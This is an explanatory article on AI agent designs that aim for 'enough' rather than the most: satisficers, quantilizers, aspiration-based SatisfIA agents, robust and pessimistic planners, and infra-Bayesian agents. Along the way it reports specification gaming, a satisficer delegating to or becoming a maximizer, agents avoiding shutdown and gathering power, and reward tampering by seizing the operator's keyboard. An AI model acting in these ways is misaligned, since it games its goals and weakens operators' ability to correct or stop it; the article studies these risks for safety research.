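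The same thing can happen when the error is in the goal. Developers usually give an agent a proxy, something measurable that tends to go with what they want. SatisfIA, a research project on agents that do not maximize, states Goodhart's law as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* describes an extreme form, in which aggressive optimization of a proxy tends to lead outside the range of situations where the proxy is useful. For example, among ordinary ways of running a factory, a lower electricity bill usually means a better-run factory, but the lowest possible bill comes from shutting the factory down or tampering with its meter.

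*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) lists several cases of specification gaming in machine learning. An agent playing a boat-racing game drove in a small circle to hit the same boost repeatedly and never finished the race. Simulated creatures meant to evolve fast walking grew long legs and fell over. Others swam by exploiting errors in the physics simulator.

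Adjusting estimates toward an average works only if the agent knows roughly how large its errors are, and the boat-racing agent had no information that finishing mattered. A defender of expected utility could have the agent spread its weight over several possible goals, as it would over several market models. This helps if one of those goals is close to the right one, but if the developers never thought of the servers, all of the goals may omit them.

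### What a satisficer leaves open

Like Slote's principle, a rule that accepts any plan with an expected saving of at least 50 does not determine which acceptable plan the agent takes, so the agent could sign contract B or switch off the cooling. Its behavior therefore depends on how its software happens to search for plans, something its developers may never have considered.

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, describes a satisficer that values each paperclip equally and has a target of nine expected paperclips. Once it is 90% sure that it has made ten, it has met its target and has no need to turn the universe into more. But Armstrong argues that if the agent can modify itself, becoming a maximizer is a very easy way to reach the target. Building a separate maximizer would also work, and that program might keep making paperclips after the satisficer's target was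 met.

A satisficer is indifferent among acceptable plans, so it doesn't prefer becoming a maximizer to making ten paperclips by hand. The word "want" in Armstrong's title is therefore too strong. The danger is that maximizing is acceptable for almost any target and takes very little planning. The instruction "Get the largest saving you can" is short, and carrying it out would meet any threshold the agent could meet. Giving that instruction to another system would be an ordinary step for an agent that already writes programs and directs other systems.

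The tie-breaker between acceptable plans has to be chosen carefully. An agent told to take the acceptable plan that requires the least effort may delegate the work because delegating is easier. Armstrong points out that an agent that maximizes its probability of having ten paperclips may count them over and over, because it will never be quite certain. Robust satisficing has a similar problem, because it maximizes the range of scenarios in which the result is acceptable. Spare generators, cash reserves and influence over the local grid would all widen that range, so an agent with a modest threshold might still seek them.

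### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the actions it ranks highest. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the design. Developers begin with a trusted distribution over actions, such as the probability that a competent human buyer would choose each purchasing plan. The agent ranks the plans by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks a plan from that fraction in proportion to the original probabilities. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%. With q = 1 the agent imitates the buyer, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer restricted to plans the buyer might conceivably choose.

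If D(a) is the buyer's probability of choosing plan a, the quantilizer's probability Q(a) is D(a)/q for plans above the cutoff and 0 for plans below it, with any plan exactly at the cutoff getting whatever probability is left. No plan therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. If C(a) is a hidden cost that the utility function omits, and C is never negative, then

expected cost = Σ Q(a)C(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q)C(a) = (1/q) × the buyer's expected cost.

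The agent doesn't need to know what the hidden cost is for this to hold.

Suppose the buyer is equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans, which save from $100 to $100,000 in steps of $100. The plan that saves $100,000 exploits a faulty meter and leads to a $2 million fine, which the developers left out of the utility function. The buyer's expected fine is $2,000. A 0.1-quantilizer picks at random from the top 100 plans, so it chooses the faulty-meter plan 1% of the time and has an expected fine of $20,000, ten times the buyer's.

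| Agent | Plans it picks from | Average saving | Expected fine | Saving minus fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator (q = 1) | 1,000 | 50 | 2 | 48 |
| q = 0.5 | 500 | 75 | 4 | 71 |
| q = 0.2 | 200 | 90 | 10 | 80 |
| q = 0.1 | 100 | 95 | 20 | 75 |
| q = 0.01 | 10 | 100 | 200 | −100 |
| Maximizer | 1 | 100 | 2,000 | −1,900 |

The best value of q here is 0.2, but finding it requires knowing the buyer's expected hidden cost. Past records are a poor guide to rare disasters. For example, a buyer with this distribution has about a 61% chance of making 500 decisions without choosing the bad plan.

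Taylor proved that no other strategy gives a better guarantee of this kind. If an agent picks some plan more than 1/q times as often as the buyer does, the hidden cost might fall entirely on that plan. Carey points out that this counts against a popular alternative, maximizing a weighted sum of reward and resemblance to human behavior. Such an agent usually settles on a single plan, and if there is a continuous range of plans, the buyer's probability of choosing exactly that one is zero, so the possible loss has no limit.

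Carey also shows that the guarantee depends heavily on the omitted factors being costs. If plans can also have unlimited hidden benefits, the buyer's average may look harmless only because large benefits offset large losses, and a quantilizer might keep the losses and drop the benefits. In that case, only imitation has a guarantee. If hidden losses are limited but hidden benefits aren't, either maximizing or imitating gives the best guarantee, depending on the numbers. *When to use quantilization* argues that for a fully general, autonomous task, it is more realistic to assume unlimited hidden effects in both directions. A purchasing agent with a fixed budget is a better candidate for quantilization, since it needs to do only somewhat better than a human buyer and most of what it could break is known.

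The bound gives little protection when many plans in the trusted distribution do hidden harm. Suppose a tenth of the buyer's plans cut the bill by overworking the machines, at a hidden cost of 100 each, and these are the plans that save the most. A 0.1-quantilizer will always choose one of them. Its expected cost is therefore 100, compared with 10 for the buyer, and this tenfold increase is the most the bound allows.

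MIRI suggests that Armstrong's argument also doesn't apply to quantilizers, provided that delegating to a maximizer is very unlikely under the trusted distribution. If the buyer would delegate to one once in 100,000 decisions, a 0.1-quantilizer will do so at most once in 10,000. This protection weakens as human buyers hand more of their work to AI agents, because delegation is then no longer rare in the data.

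Carey tested quantilizers on three games with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, a car in a valley had to reach a finish line but was rewarded for moving right. In another, a simulated hopping robot had to travel forward but was rewarded for leaning forward. In the third, a pinball player could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer did not want. Agents trained to maximize the flawed reward exploited it in all three games, and the quantilizers did better at the intended tasks.

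Quantilizers compared less favorably with plain imitation. A 0.01-quantilizer clearly beat it in the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games. The theoretical guarantee applied only in pinball. The quantilizers also only approximated the distribution that the theorem describes, because they were neural networks trained on the best of a few hundred or a few thousand recorded games.

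*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) analyzes an agent whose reward signal is sometimes false, for instance because a sensor has failed. The agent visits every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward above a cutoff. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and 1% of states give false readings, the best cutoff is 0.9. If at least 10% of all states pass, at most 10% of those give false readings, so the agent's average true reward is at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A maximizer would go to the state with the highest reading, which may well be false.

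### How the guarantee weakens over many steps

The factor of 1/q applies to one decision. If an agent quantilizes each of five trades separately with q = 0.1, a given sequence of trades can become 10⁵ times as likely as it would be with the human buyer. Suppose the buyer places a large order just before the market closes in one trade out of ten, and five such orders in a row would push up the price for everyone. If the buyer's trades are independent, the buyer places five in a row once in 100,000 sequences. If large late orders always rank in the top tenth, the quantilizer places five in a row every time, even though each trade looks normal on its own.

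Developers can avoid this by having the agent quantilize once, over complete plans for the whole period. The factor of 10 then applies to everything the agent does. But the number of complete plans grows exponentially with the number of steps, so ranking them one by one soon becomes impossible. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an efficient algorithm for quantilizing in Markov decision processes, models with a list of states and known probabilities for where each action leads. In that setting, quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than maximizing.

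This design also makes the agent much less capable. An agent that chooses from the top tenth of the buyer's plans for a year does only about as well as the buyer would in one of their best years out of ten. A smaller q would allow more improvement but raise the possible harm in proportion.

### Aspirations passed from state to state

SatisfIA, a project Jobst Heitzig leads at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, designs agents that try to meet an aspiration, which is a target value or range. It does not assume that more of anything is better. For example, a climate-managing system might have to keep warming between zero and two degrees without reducing world output. An ordinary satisficer with a minimum target can exceed it by any amount, but an agent with an aspiration fails if it far exceeds its target.

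In the project's simplest algorithm, the aspiration is an exact expected total. Suppose the factory's agent buys diesel for the backup generators, which use 25 barrels a week on average. A depot sells either 30 or 60 barrels per visit. The agent can reserve a truck that is certain to reach the depot, take a standby truck that reaches it with probability 2/3, or make no trip.

The agent first calculates the lowest and highest expected total it could achieve after each action. It then sets the aspiration for each action to the value in that action's range closest to 25.

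| Action | Lowest expected total | Highest expected total | Aspiration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved truck | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| Standby truck | 20 | 40 | 25 |
| No trip | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Next, it picks one action whose aspiration is at or above 25 and one whose aspiration is at or below 25, then chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average aspiration 25. If the two actions are taking the reserved truck to buy 30 barrels and making no trip, it takes the truck with probability 5/6, because 5/6 × 30 = 25.

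The standby truck can meet the aspiration alone, but the agent then has to revise its target when it learns whether the truck arrived. It does this by keeping the target at the same relative position within the achievable range:

new target = lowest + λ × (highest − lowest), where λ = (25 − 20)/(40 − 20) = 1/4.

At the depot, the achievable range is 30 to 60, so the new target is 37.5. The agent buys 30 barrels with probability 3/4 and 60 with probability 1/4. If the truck never arrives, the target becomes 0. The overall expectation is again 2/3 × 37.5 + 1/3 × 0 = 25.

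Heitzig and colleagues prove that this always works if the world model is correct and the original target is achievable. The proof works backward from the final step. Randomizing between two actions gives the right average at each state, and rescaling targets proportionally preserves that average when the next state is random. The guarantee doesn't cover targets outside the achievable range. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) finds a related problem in a different model of satisficing, where exploration never settles if the satisfaction level is too high.

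Guaranteeing only an expected total does little to constrain how an agent behaves. The agent could reach its target by tossing a weighted coin and then either maximizing or minimizing throughout. If asked to restore the average pre-industrial temperature, it might randomize between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The project therefore relies on safety criteria to choose among the ways of reaching the target. Candidate criteria include how much the agent randomizes, how much it changes its surroundings, how unusual its behavior is and how much power it gains to alter the world.

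In the diesel example, a criterion that penalizes variation favors the reserved truck over the standby truck. The standard deviation of the total is about 11 barrels if the agent takes the reserved truck or stays home, and about 21 if it uses the standby truck. Using the standby truck also creates a one-in-six chance that 60 barrels arrive at once.

The design relies mostly on these criteria, and Goodhart's law applies to them too. An agent that strictly minimizes a flawed measure of side effects will look for plans that the measure gets wrong. To find the achievable ranges, the algorithm also has to work out what a maximizer and a minimizer would do, so the agent contains a maximizing plan that it must not carry out. The project also assumes that developers write the decision algorithm by hand and keep it separate from the world model, which rules out an agent whose decisions all come from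 a single trained network.

### Learning to hit a target

Before the project turned to planning with a known model, an intern working with Heitzig tried to build aspirations into Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent learns by trial and error to estimate the future reward of each action. In the simplest version, a fixed setting determines where between the worst and best action the agent aims at every step. When the agent repeatedly chose among slot machines with different payouts, its total reward rose linearly with the setting, so developers could choose the setting that gave the total they wanted. In a boat-racing task, where actions also affect what happens next, the relationship was curved, and nobody could tell in advance what total a given setting would produce.

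Passing a target from step to step was harder, because subtracting each reward from the target can leave a remainder the agent cannot reach. An agent that aims for 10 and receives 15 on its first step would need −5 from the remaining steps, which may offer no negative rewards. Rescaling the target avoids this in theory, but it performed worse in early training because the agent underestimated what it could achieve later. It took the largest rewards available, overshot the target, and then avoided rewards near the end to bring the average down.

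A maximizer only needs to identify the best action, so its estimates can all be too low as long as they rank the actions correctly. An agent aiming for a particular total needs accurate estimates. In a later version, rescaling did worse than subtraction after 100,000 training steps and matched it after a million. The method still did badly at finding the exit of an empty grid, one of the easiest tasks in the field. Aiming for enough made these agents less extreme but more dependent on accurate beliefs, which agents lack under deep uncertainty.

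### Do language models stop at enough?

A developer could simply tell a language model to keep a quantity near a target. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, would do so over 100 steps. Both largely succeeded when they had one quantity to hold steady against random changes.

When the task had two independent quantities, each with a target of 100, both models sometimes raised one far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o-mini kept both close to 100 for 41 steps, then began adding to the second at almost every step and finished 227 above the target. In another, it increased the amount it added by five at nearly every step until it was adding 325 at a time, and it finished almost 11,000 above the target.

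In another test, the models divided ten units per step between two goods. Each additional unit of a good was worth less than the one before, so an even split was best. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku started with fairly even splits, drifted toward the first good, and gave it everything from the eleventh step on. It finished with 1,076 units of the first good and 154 of the second. Reminding the models to balance the goods helped, but GPT-4o-mini still failed in the same way in at least one run with the reminder. Some runs went well to the end, but Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that models usually did not recover once they went wrong.

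Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these failures to a runaway maximizer, but the models were not maximizing their reward. The reward fell as a quantity moved past its target, and the models received it after every step. A competent reward maximizer would have stopped at 100. Another of their hypotheses, that a model increasingly continues the pattern of its own recent actions, fits better. Increases of exactly five look like a continued number sequence. In a separate test about harvesting a renewable resource, GPT-4o-mini cycled through harvests of 2, 3 and 4 while the stock stayed at its maximum, which achieved nothing. But this hypothesis would not explain why the failures appeared with two targets and hardly ever with one.

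Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose their examples to illustrate types of failure and do not report how often such failures occur overall. They suspect that training adds different rewards linearly, which can make it optimal to pursue one and neglect the rest. They suggest training with utilities that grow more slowly as a quantity increases. Three Laws, the research group behind the benchmark, published an agenda for this approach in December 2025.

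Evidence on later models is mixed. *SimulCost* (2026) describes a benchmark in which models tune physics simulations and every attempt adds to the cost. Experts who read the logs found models that reached an acceptable result early but kept looking for the optimal one, despite explicit instructions about the cost. They also found models that stopped too soon. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026), models including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6.1 Sol bought produce for a simulated business over many weeks. Across 485 runs, every model bought between 5% and 42% less than a simple fixed rule, and runs with smaller purchases also earned less. Several models increased their protection against shortages over time, even in calm periods, but their total purchases stayed below the rule's. The task had no upper target, so it doesn't test whether the models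 would keep to one.

Developers can rely less on the model when the quantity being limited is easy to measure. For diesel in a tank, for example, ordinary software can refuse any order that would exceed the limit, whatever the model decides.

### Do satisficers seek power too?

Many researchers expect a capable maximizer to resist being switched off and to gather resources, because both help with almost any goal. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, argue that the cause is retargetability rather than maximizing. A decision rule is retargetable if changing the utility function can redirect it from one outcome to another. Satisficers and quantilizers are also retargetable.

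Aiming for enough instead of the most does not make an agent more likely to accept shutdown, because most of the outcomes it can reach still require staying in operation. Suppose an agent can reach four outcomes, one by letting its operators shut it down and three by staying in operation, and that its utilities for them are 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. There are 24 possible orders. A maximizer accepts shutdown in the 6 where shutdown has a utility of 4. A satisficer that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 accepts shutdown half the time in the 12 orders where shutdown has a utility of 3 or 4, and never in the other 12. Averaged over all 24 orders, each agent avoids shutdown three quarters of the time.

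An agent that ignored its utilities and picked an outcome at random would also avoid shutdown three quarters of the time. The count therefore does not measure how strongly an agent would resist shutdown, and developers do not assign utilities to outcomes at random. The argument does refute the idea that a low target alone makes an agent safe.

Quantilizers and aspiration-based agents each have a further safeguard. Turner and Tadepalli's result for quantilizers uses a trusted distribution in which every outcome is equally likely, but a distribution drawn from human behavior would not be uniform. If the people in the data resist a legitimate instruction to stop 1% of the time, a quantilizer will resist at most 2% of the time with q = 0.5 and at most 10% with q = 0.1, whatever its utilities are. The 10% limit is far too high for a shutdown instruction. SatisfIA's agents could apply a criterion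 against gaining power, but someone has to define power well enough for software to measure it. It may be safer to leave the shutdown decision out of the agent's ranking and have the operators' instruction stop the agent directly.

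## AI agents that guard against the worst plausible model

An agent that aims for a target can rely on hitting it only if its world model is right. To guard against a wrong model, the agent can use a set of models and judge each plan by its worst expected result under any of them. The factory's agent used this rule when it signed B, whose lowest expected saving was higher than A's or C's.

### Maxmin expected utility and the Ellsberg urn

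The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave this rule a set of axioms in 1989. Economists call it maxmin expected utility, and it explains the usual choices about Ellsberg's urn of 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones. If each bet pays $100 and the set of priors contains every possible mixture, the expected winnings are:

| Bet | Lowest expected winnings | Highest expected winnings |
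|---|---|---|
| Red | $33 | $33 |
| Black | $0 | $67 |
| Black or yellow | $67 | $67 |
| Red or yellow | $33 | $100 |

The agent compares the lowest figures, so it prefers red to black, and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", as most people do.

Gilboa and Schmeidler allow this pattern by weakening the independence axiom, which their agent has to satisfy only when the same sure payoff is mixed into both options. Another of their axioms makes the agent value hedging. A bet on black or yellow alone is worth $0 to it. But if it tosses a fair coin and bets on black after heads and yellow after tails, it has a one-in-three chance of winning whatever the urn contains, so the combination is worth $33. An expected utility maximizer never gains by tossing a coin between two options.

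The theorem derives the set of priors from the agent's preferences, much as Savage's theorem derives a single prior. A wide set could therefore mean that the evidence is poor or that the agent strongly dislikes ambiguity. The designer of an AI agent has to choose the set, and that single choice settles both how poor the agent takes the evidence to be and how strongly it dislikes ambiguity.

### Robust reinforcement learning

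In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards which actions to take, often in a simulator that differs from the real world. Robust reinforcement learning surrounds the simulator's probabilities with an uncertainty set and plans for the worst member. The central formula is the robust Bellman equation, which *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (2021) credits to Nilim and El Ghaoui and to Iyengar. In the form used in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026), it is

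V(s) = maxₐ { r(s, a) + γ × min over q in Q(s, a) of E_q[V(s′)] }.

V(s) is the value of being in state s, r(s, a) is the immediate reward for taking action a in that state, and s′ is the next state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Q(s, a) is the set of plausible probability distributions over the next state. The ordinary Bellman equation is the same except that Q(s, a) contains only one distribution. A planner can solve either equation by starting with a guess for V and applying the formula repeatedly until the values settle.

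Suppose a machine in working order tomorrow is worth 100, a broken one is worth 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A new setting earns 12 today with an estimated 5% chance of a breakdown, and the old setting earns 5 with a 1% chance. The new setting is worth 12 + 0.9 × 95 = 97.5 and the old one 5 + 0.9 × 99 = 94.1, so an ordinary planner picks the new one. If the chance of a breakdown could plausibly be as high as 15% for the new setting and 2% for the old, their worst-case values are 88.5 and 93.2, and a robust planner keeps the old one. It would switch if more data brought the new setting's upper limit below about 9.8%.

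The equation lets the worst case differ independently for each state and action, an assumption called rectangularity. Without it, even finding the worst case for a fixed plan can be NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. But the assumption can add possibilities that the evidence excludes. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes an agent that repeatedly chooses between two actions. In one model, the first action always leads to a reward of 1 and the second to a reward of 0. In the other, the rewards are swapped.

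An agent that ignores its history can do no better than toss a coin every time. With γ at 0.9, that guarantees a discounted total of 2.37 out of a possible 4.74. An agent that tosses a coin once, observes the result, and then sticks to the action that yields reward guarantees 4.29. Under rectangularity, both actions could yield no reward, so the guaranteed total is 0 for every plan. An agent that uses the robust Bellman equation therefore has no reason to look for the rewarding action, although it could identify that action in one step under either model.

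### How large should the set be?

Designers usually define the set of plausible models as those within a chosen distance of the estimated model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives an example with four possible next states and estimated probabilities of 10%, 30%, 40% and 20%. A set with a radius of 0.1, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common statistical distance, includes probabilities of 15%, 35%, 35% and 15% but not 50%, 50%, 0% and 0%. Some designers avoid choosing a set by training a second agent to disturb the first. The survey reports that simulated walkers trained this way keep their center of gravity lower, but nobody can certify how large a disturbance they will withstand.

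Dam, Panaganti and colleagues (2025) added uncertainty sets to tree search, a method of planning by simulating many sequences of actions, in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning*. In one test, an agent crosses a frozen lake to reach a goal and sometimes slips. The planners assumed a 30% chance of slipping. When the real chance was 50%, the standard planner succeeded 7% of the time, and a robust planner succeeded 20%. This robust planner used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another.

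Robustness to a wrong model can't fully explain the robust planner's advantage. When the model was exactly right, the robust planner succeeded 32% of the time and the standard one only 10%. The standard planner was evidently doing badly for some other reason, and caution happened to help. The choice of distance also mattered a great deal, since a robust planner that used total variation instead succeeded only 12% of the time. Dam and colleagues also found that larger sets helped when the planner's model was too optimistic, but could reduce performance when it wasn't.

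### Setting a target instead of a size

*Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (2024) describes two problems with fixing the size of the set of plausible models in advance. A set wide enough to include the true one may be so wide that the plan is overcautious. The radius that sets the size is also hard to interpret. Most factory owners could say how much they need to save, but few could say whether they want a Wasserstein radius of 0.3 or 0.6.

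Long, Sim and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Satisficing*, therefore have the designer set a target τ. Their method looks for the plan with the smallest number k, at least 0, for which

E_P[payoff] ≥ τ − k × d(P, P̂) for every distribution P,

where P̂ is the estimate and d is a distance, such as Wasserstein's. If the estimate is right, the distance is 0 and the plan meets the target. Otherwise it may fall short, but by no more than k for each unit of distance. The number k is called the plan's fragility.

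In the factory example, distance is the number of percentage points of probability that move from scenario 1 (cheap power) to scenario 4 (severe shortage). A's expected saving starts at 73 and falls by 3 per point, and B's starts at 62 and falls by 0.4 per point. With a target of 50, the ratio of shortfall to distance is worst when all 50 points have moved. A then falls short by 127 and B by 8. Dividing by 50 gives fragilities of 2.54 for A and 0.16 for B, so the agent signs B. C is ruled out because it misses the target even at the estimate.

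An agent that fixes the set's size signs A if at most 4 points could move and B if 5 points could. An agent that fixes the target signs B for any target up to 62 and A for targets above 62 and up to 73.

Info-gap theory ranks contracts only by the distance to the first failure, so it put contract Z last because of a billing quirk that left it $1,000 short. Fragility divides each shortfall by its distance from the estimate. X scores 8, Y scores 3 and Z scores 1, so Z comes first. If the quirk cost $500,000 instead, Z's fragility would be 540 and it would come last again, whether or not the quirk was likely to matter. The designer still has to choose a distance, as in info-gap theory.

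In *Robust Satisficing MDPs*, Ruan, Zhou and colleagues (2023) applied the method to Markov decision processes and compared it with robust planning in a test where an agent swims along a river. They gave each planner the true probabilities, recorded the return it promised, and then tested its plan in 1,000 altered versions of the river. The last column below is the promised return plus the median difference they report.

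| Design | Setting | Promised return | Median return delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary maximizer | none | 58.6 | 54.2 |
| Robust planner | radius 0.3 | 38.6 | 54.2 |
| Robust planner | radius 1.5 | 11.3 | 54.3 |
| Robust satisficer | target at 80% of the maximum | 46.9 | 53.0 |
| Robust satisficer | target at 50% of the maximum | 29.3 | 52.9 |

The robust satisficer's guarantees were more informative than the robust planner's because they were closer to its actual performance. But all the designs performed about the same, and the ordinary maximizer did as well as any. In a separate test, where planners had to estimate the probabilities from small samples, Ruan and colleagues found that robust satisficing usually did better both on average and in its worse runs. Robust satisficing used to be slow to compute, but their algorithm solved their largest problem in 9 seconds, compared with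 about 552 for a commercial solver.

Results outside reinforcement learning are also favorable. Long, Sim and Zhou tested robust satisficing on investment portfolios and on stocking a supply network, and found that it reduced the optimizer's curse by producing solutions that did better on new data. *Robust Conic Satisficing* (2021) cites experiments in which it generally beat robust optimization at learning from labeled examples, when the experimenters tuned the target for robust satisficing the same way as the size of the uncertainty set for robust optimization.

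*Robust Bayesian Satisficing* (Saday, Yıldırım and Tekin, 2023) adapts robust satisficing to cases where each trial is expensive and the agent has to learn what its actions do. The algorithm takes the action with the lowest estimated fragility, using optimistic estimates so that it keeps trying actions it knows little about. Its average shortfall shrinks toward zero over time, as long as conditions don't shift too far from the estimate.

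Newer versions change what the target applies to. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) limits how far actual results fall short of the target, whereas the original method limits only the expected shortfall. A factory with a loan payment due would care about the actual result. *Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (2026) applies the idea to combining several classifiers, in case the mix of categories in use differs from the mix in the reference data.

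### A pessimist with a mentor

Robust reinforcement learning assumes the agent already knows all the probabilities approximately. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, object that learning these probabilities would require observing the failures the agent is supposed to avoid. Their agent instead starts with a countable collection of world-models and gives each a prior probability, which it updates by Bayes' rule.

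A number β between 0 and 1 sets how pessimistic the agent is. The agent selects models from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds β. It then follows the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. If four models have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%, an agent with β = 0.95 plans for the worst of the first three. Raising β to 0.99 adds the fourth.

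Pessimism discourages the agent from trying anything new, so Cohen and Hutter add a mentor, either a human or a policy already known to be safe. At each step, the agent randomly draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its beliefs, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. If the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses when every plan has a worst-case value of 0, the lowest possible.

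With probability 1, the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and the probability that it asks the mentor falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives 1/2, and the mentor chooses between them by tossing a fair coin. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened. For any such event E that is simple enough for the agent's models to detect, the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

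1 − (1 − β)/(c × w),

where w is the prior probability of the true world-model. To find c, imagine a "doom" model that matches the true one until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. The number c is the prior probability of this doom model divided by w.

The proof works because the two models make identical predictions until E happens, so the doom model stays exactly c times as probable as the true one. If β is high enough to include the doom model, any plan that causes E has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent will choose another plan or ask the mentor.

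This is useful protection against a badly specified goal. If nobody has ever switched off the cooling in the factory's server room, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't be the first to do so, even if its developers never told it that the servers matter. But the theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones, so the agent may be just as reluctant to sign with a new supplier until the mentor has done so.

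The required pessimism can be extreme. If w is 1% and c is one in a thousand, a 99% guarantee needs a β of 99.99999%. Cohen and Hutter point out that w can rise a great deal if the mentor is in control for a while first, but even with w at 90%, the same guarantee would need a β of 99.9991%.

The guarantees also assume that the true world is among the agent's models, that the mentor's policy is among its models of the mentor, that real rewards never fall below some positive minimum, and that the mentor does not cause the catastrophe. Nobody can run the agent as defined except with very simple models. The performance results apply only in the long run, with no limit on how long that takes.

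Cohen and Hutter also suggest, more tentatively, that pessimism discourages an agent from tampering with its own reward. The agent may be unsure whether its reward is the number that an operator types or the operator's actual satisfaction. An ordinary Bayesian agent might seize the keyboard to find out. A pessimistic agent that takes both possibilities seriously would expect little reward from this, because its reward may be the operator's satisfaction, and seizing the keyboard would leave the operator unsatisfied.

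### Worlds the agent cannot model exactly

The assumption that one of the agent's models matches the true world is implausible for a capable agent, because the world contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complicated. A Bayesian agent can become very confident in one of its models even if all of them are wrong. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, relaxes the assumption by letting a hypothesis be a set of probability distributions.

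A hypothesis of this kind can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. It might predict the factory's weekday electricity prices and allow any price on weekends. It is correct if its weekday predictions are correct, however complicated the weekend market is. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), by Appel and Kosoy, includes hypotheses that predict the result of only one recommended action in each state. The agent judges each plan by its worst expected result over the set. At least one hypothesis still has to be correct, but it can be much simpler than the world.

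Worst-case agents have trouble keeping to a plan when they learn something, as Ellsberg's urn illustrates. Before the draw, the agent prefers a bet on "black or yellow", which guarantees an expected $67, to a bet on "red or yellow", which guarantees only an expected $33. Suppose it bets on "black or yellow", learns that the ball isn't yellow, and may now switch. If it updates each prior by Bayes' rule, the probability of red is at least one third, while the probability of black could be 0, so it switches to "red or yellow".

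Infra-Bayesianism prevents this by having each distribution carry forward the expected winnings from the possibilities that the observation has ruled out. If the urn holds b black balls, black now scores

100 × b/90 + 100 × (60 − b)/90 = 66.7,

whatever b is. Red scores 33.3 + 100 × (60 − b)/90, which can be as low as 33.3, so the agent keeps its bet. The price of this consistency is that its choice depends on something that can no longer happen. If yellow had paid nothing, the same agent with the same information would prefer red.

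*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a small working agent of this kind. They tested it on a game in which one slot machine pays 1 with probability 0.7 and another pays 1 with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the first machine also has a small chance of costing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world and planned for the worst case.

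| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did much better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, no better than one with the right prior, and far worse in worlds that were mostly safe. The comparison is harsh on the Bayesian, which would not need a very accurate prior to be careful here. The regret figures imply that in a risky world, the better machine has about a 1% chance of causing the catastrophe each time, for an expected loss of 10. An agent that knew which machine paid better would gain only 0.4 by using it, so it would avoid that machine if it thought the chance of a risky world was above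 about 4%.

Infra-Bayesianism can also represent environments that respond to the agent's policy, such as a competitor that predicts what the agent will do. Aryal and colleagues tested this on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will leave behind an open box containing $1. Their agent correctly took only the closed box when the predictor was more than 55% accurate. But they had told the agent how the whole game worked, so it didn't have to learn anything.

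None of these tests involves planning over several steps, and the agent handles only small numbers of hypotheses. The theory has advanced further than the tests. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives a learning algorithm for repeated choices and proves limits on how far its performance can fall below what the correct hypothesis guarantees.

### When every action looks terrible

The main objection to all worst-case designs is that a large enough set of models makes every action look terrible. Suppose the factory's agent adds a model in which a cyberattack closes the plant and costs 1,000, whichever contract it has signed. The worst expected result is then −1,000 for A, B and C, as well as for a contract that loses money in every other model. If the attack cost 1,001 under B, the agent would reject B for that reason alone.

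An agent that guards against the worst plausible model can't escape the worst case by doing nothing, because inaction has one too, although critics call this approach paralysis. When the worst cases of all its options tie, the agent needs a tie-breaker, as a satisficer does. Cohen and Hutter cite 2003 experiments by Gaskett in which planning for the worst possible return did more harm than good.

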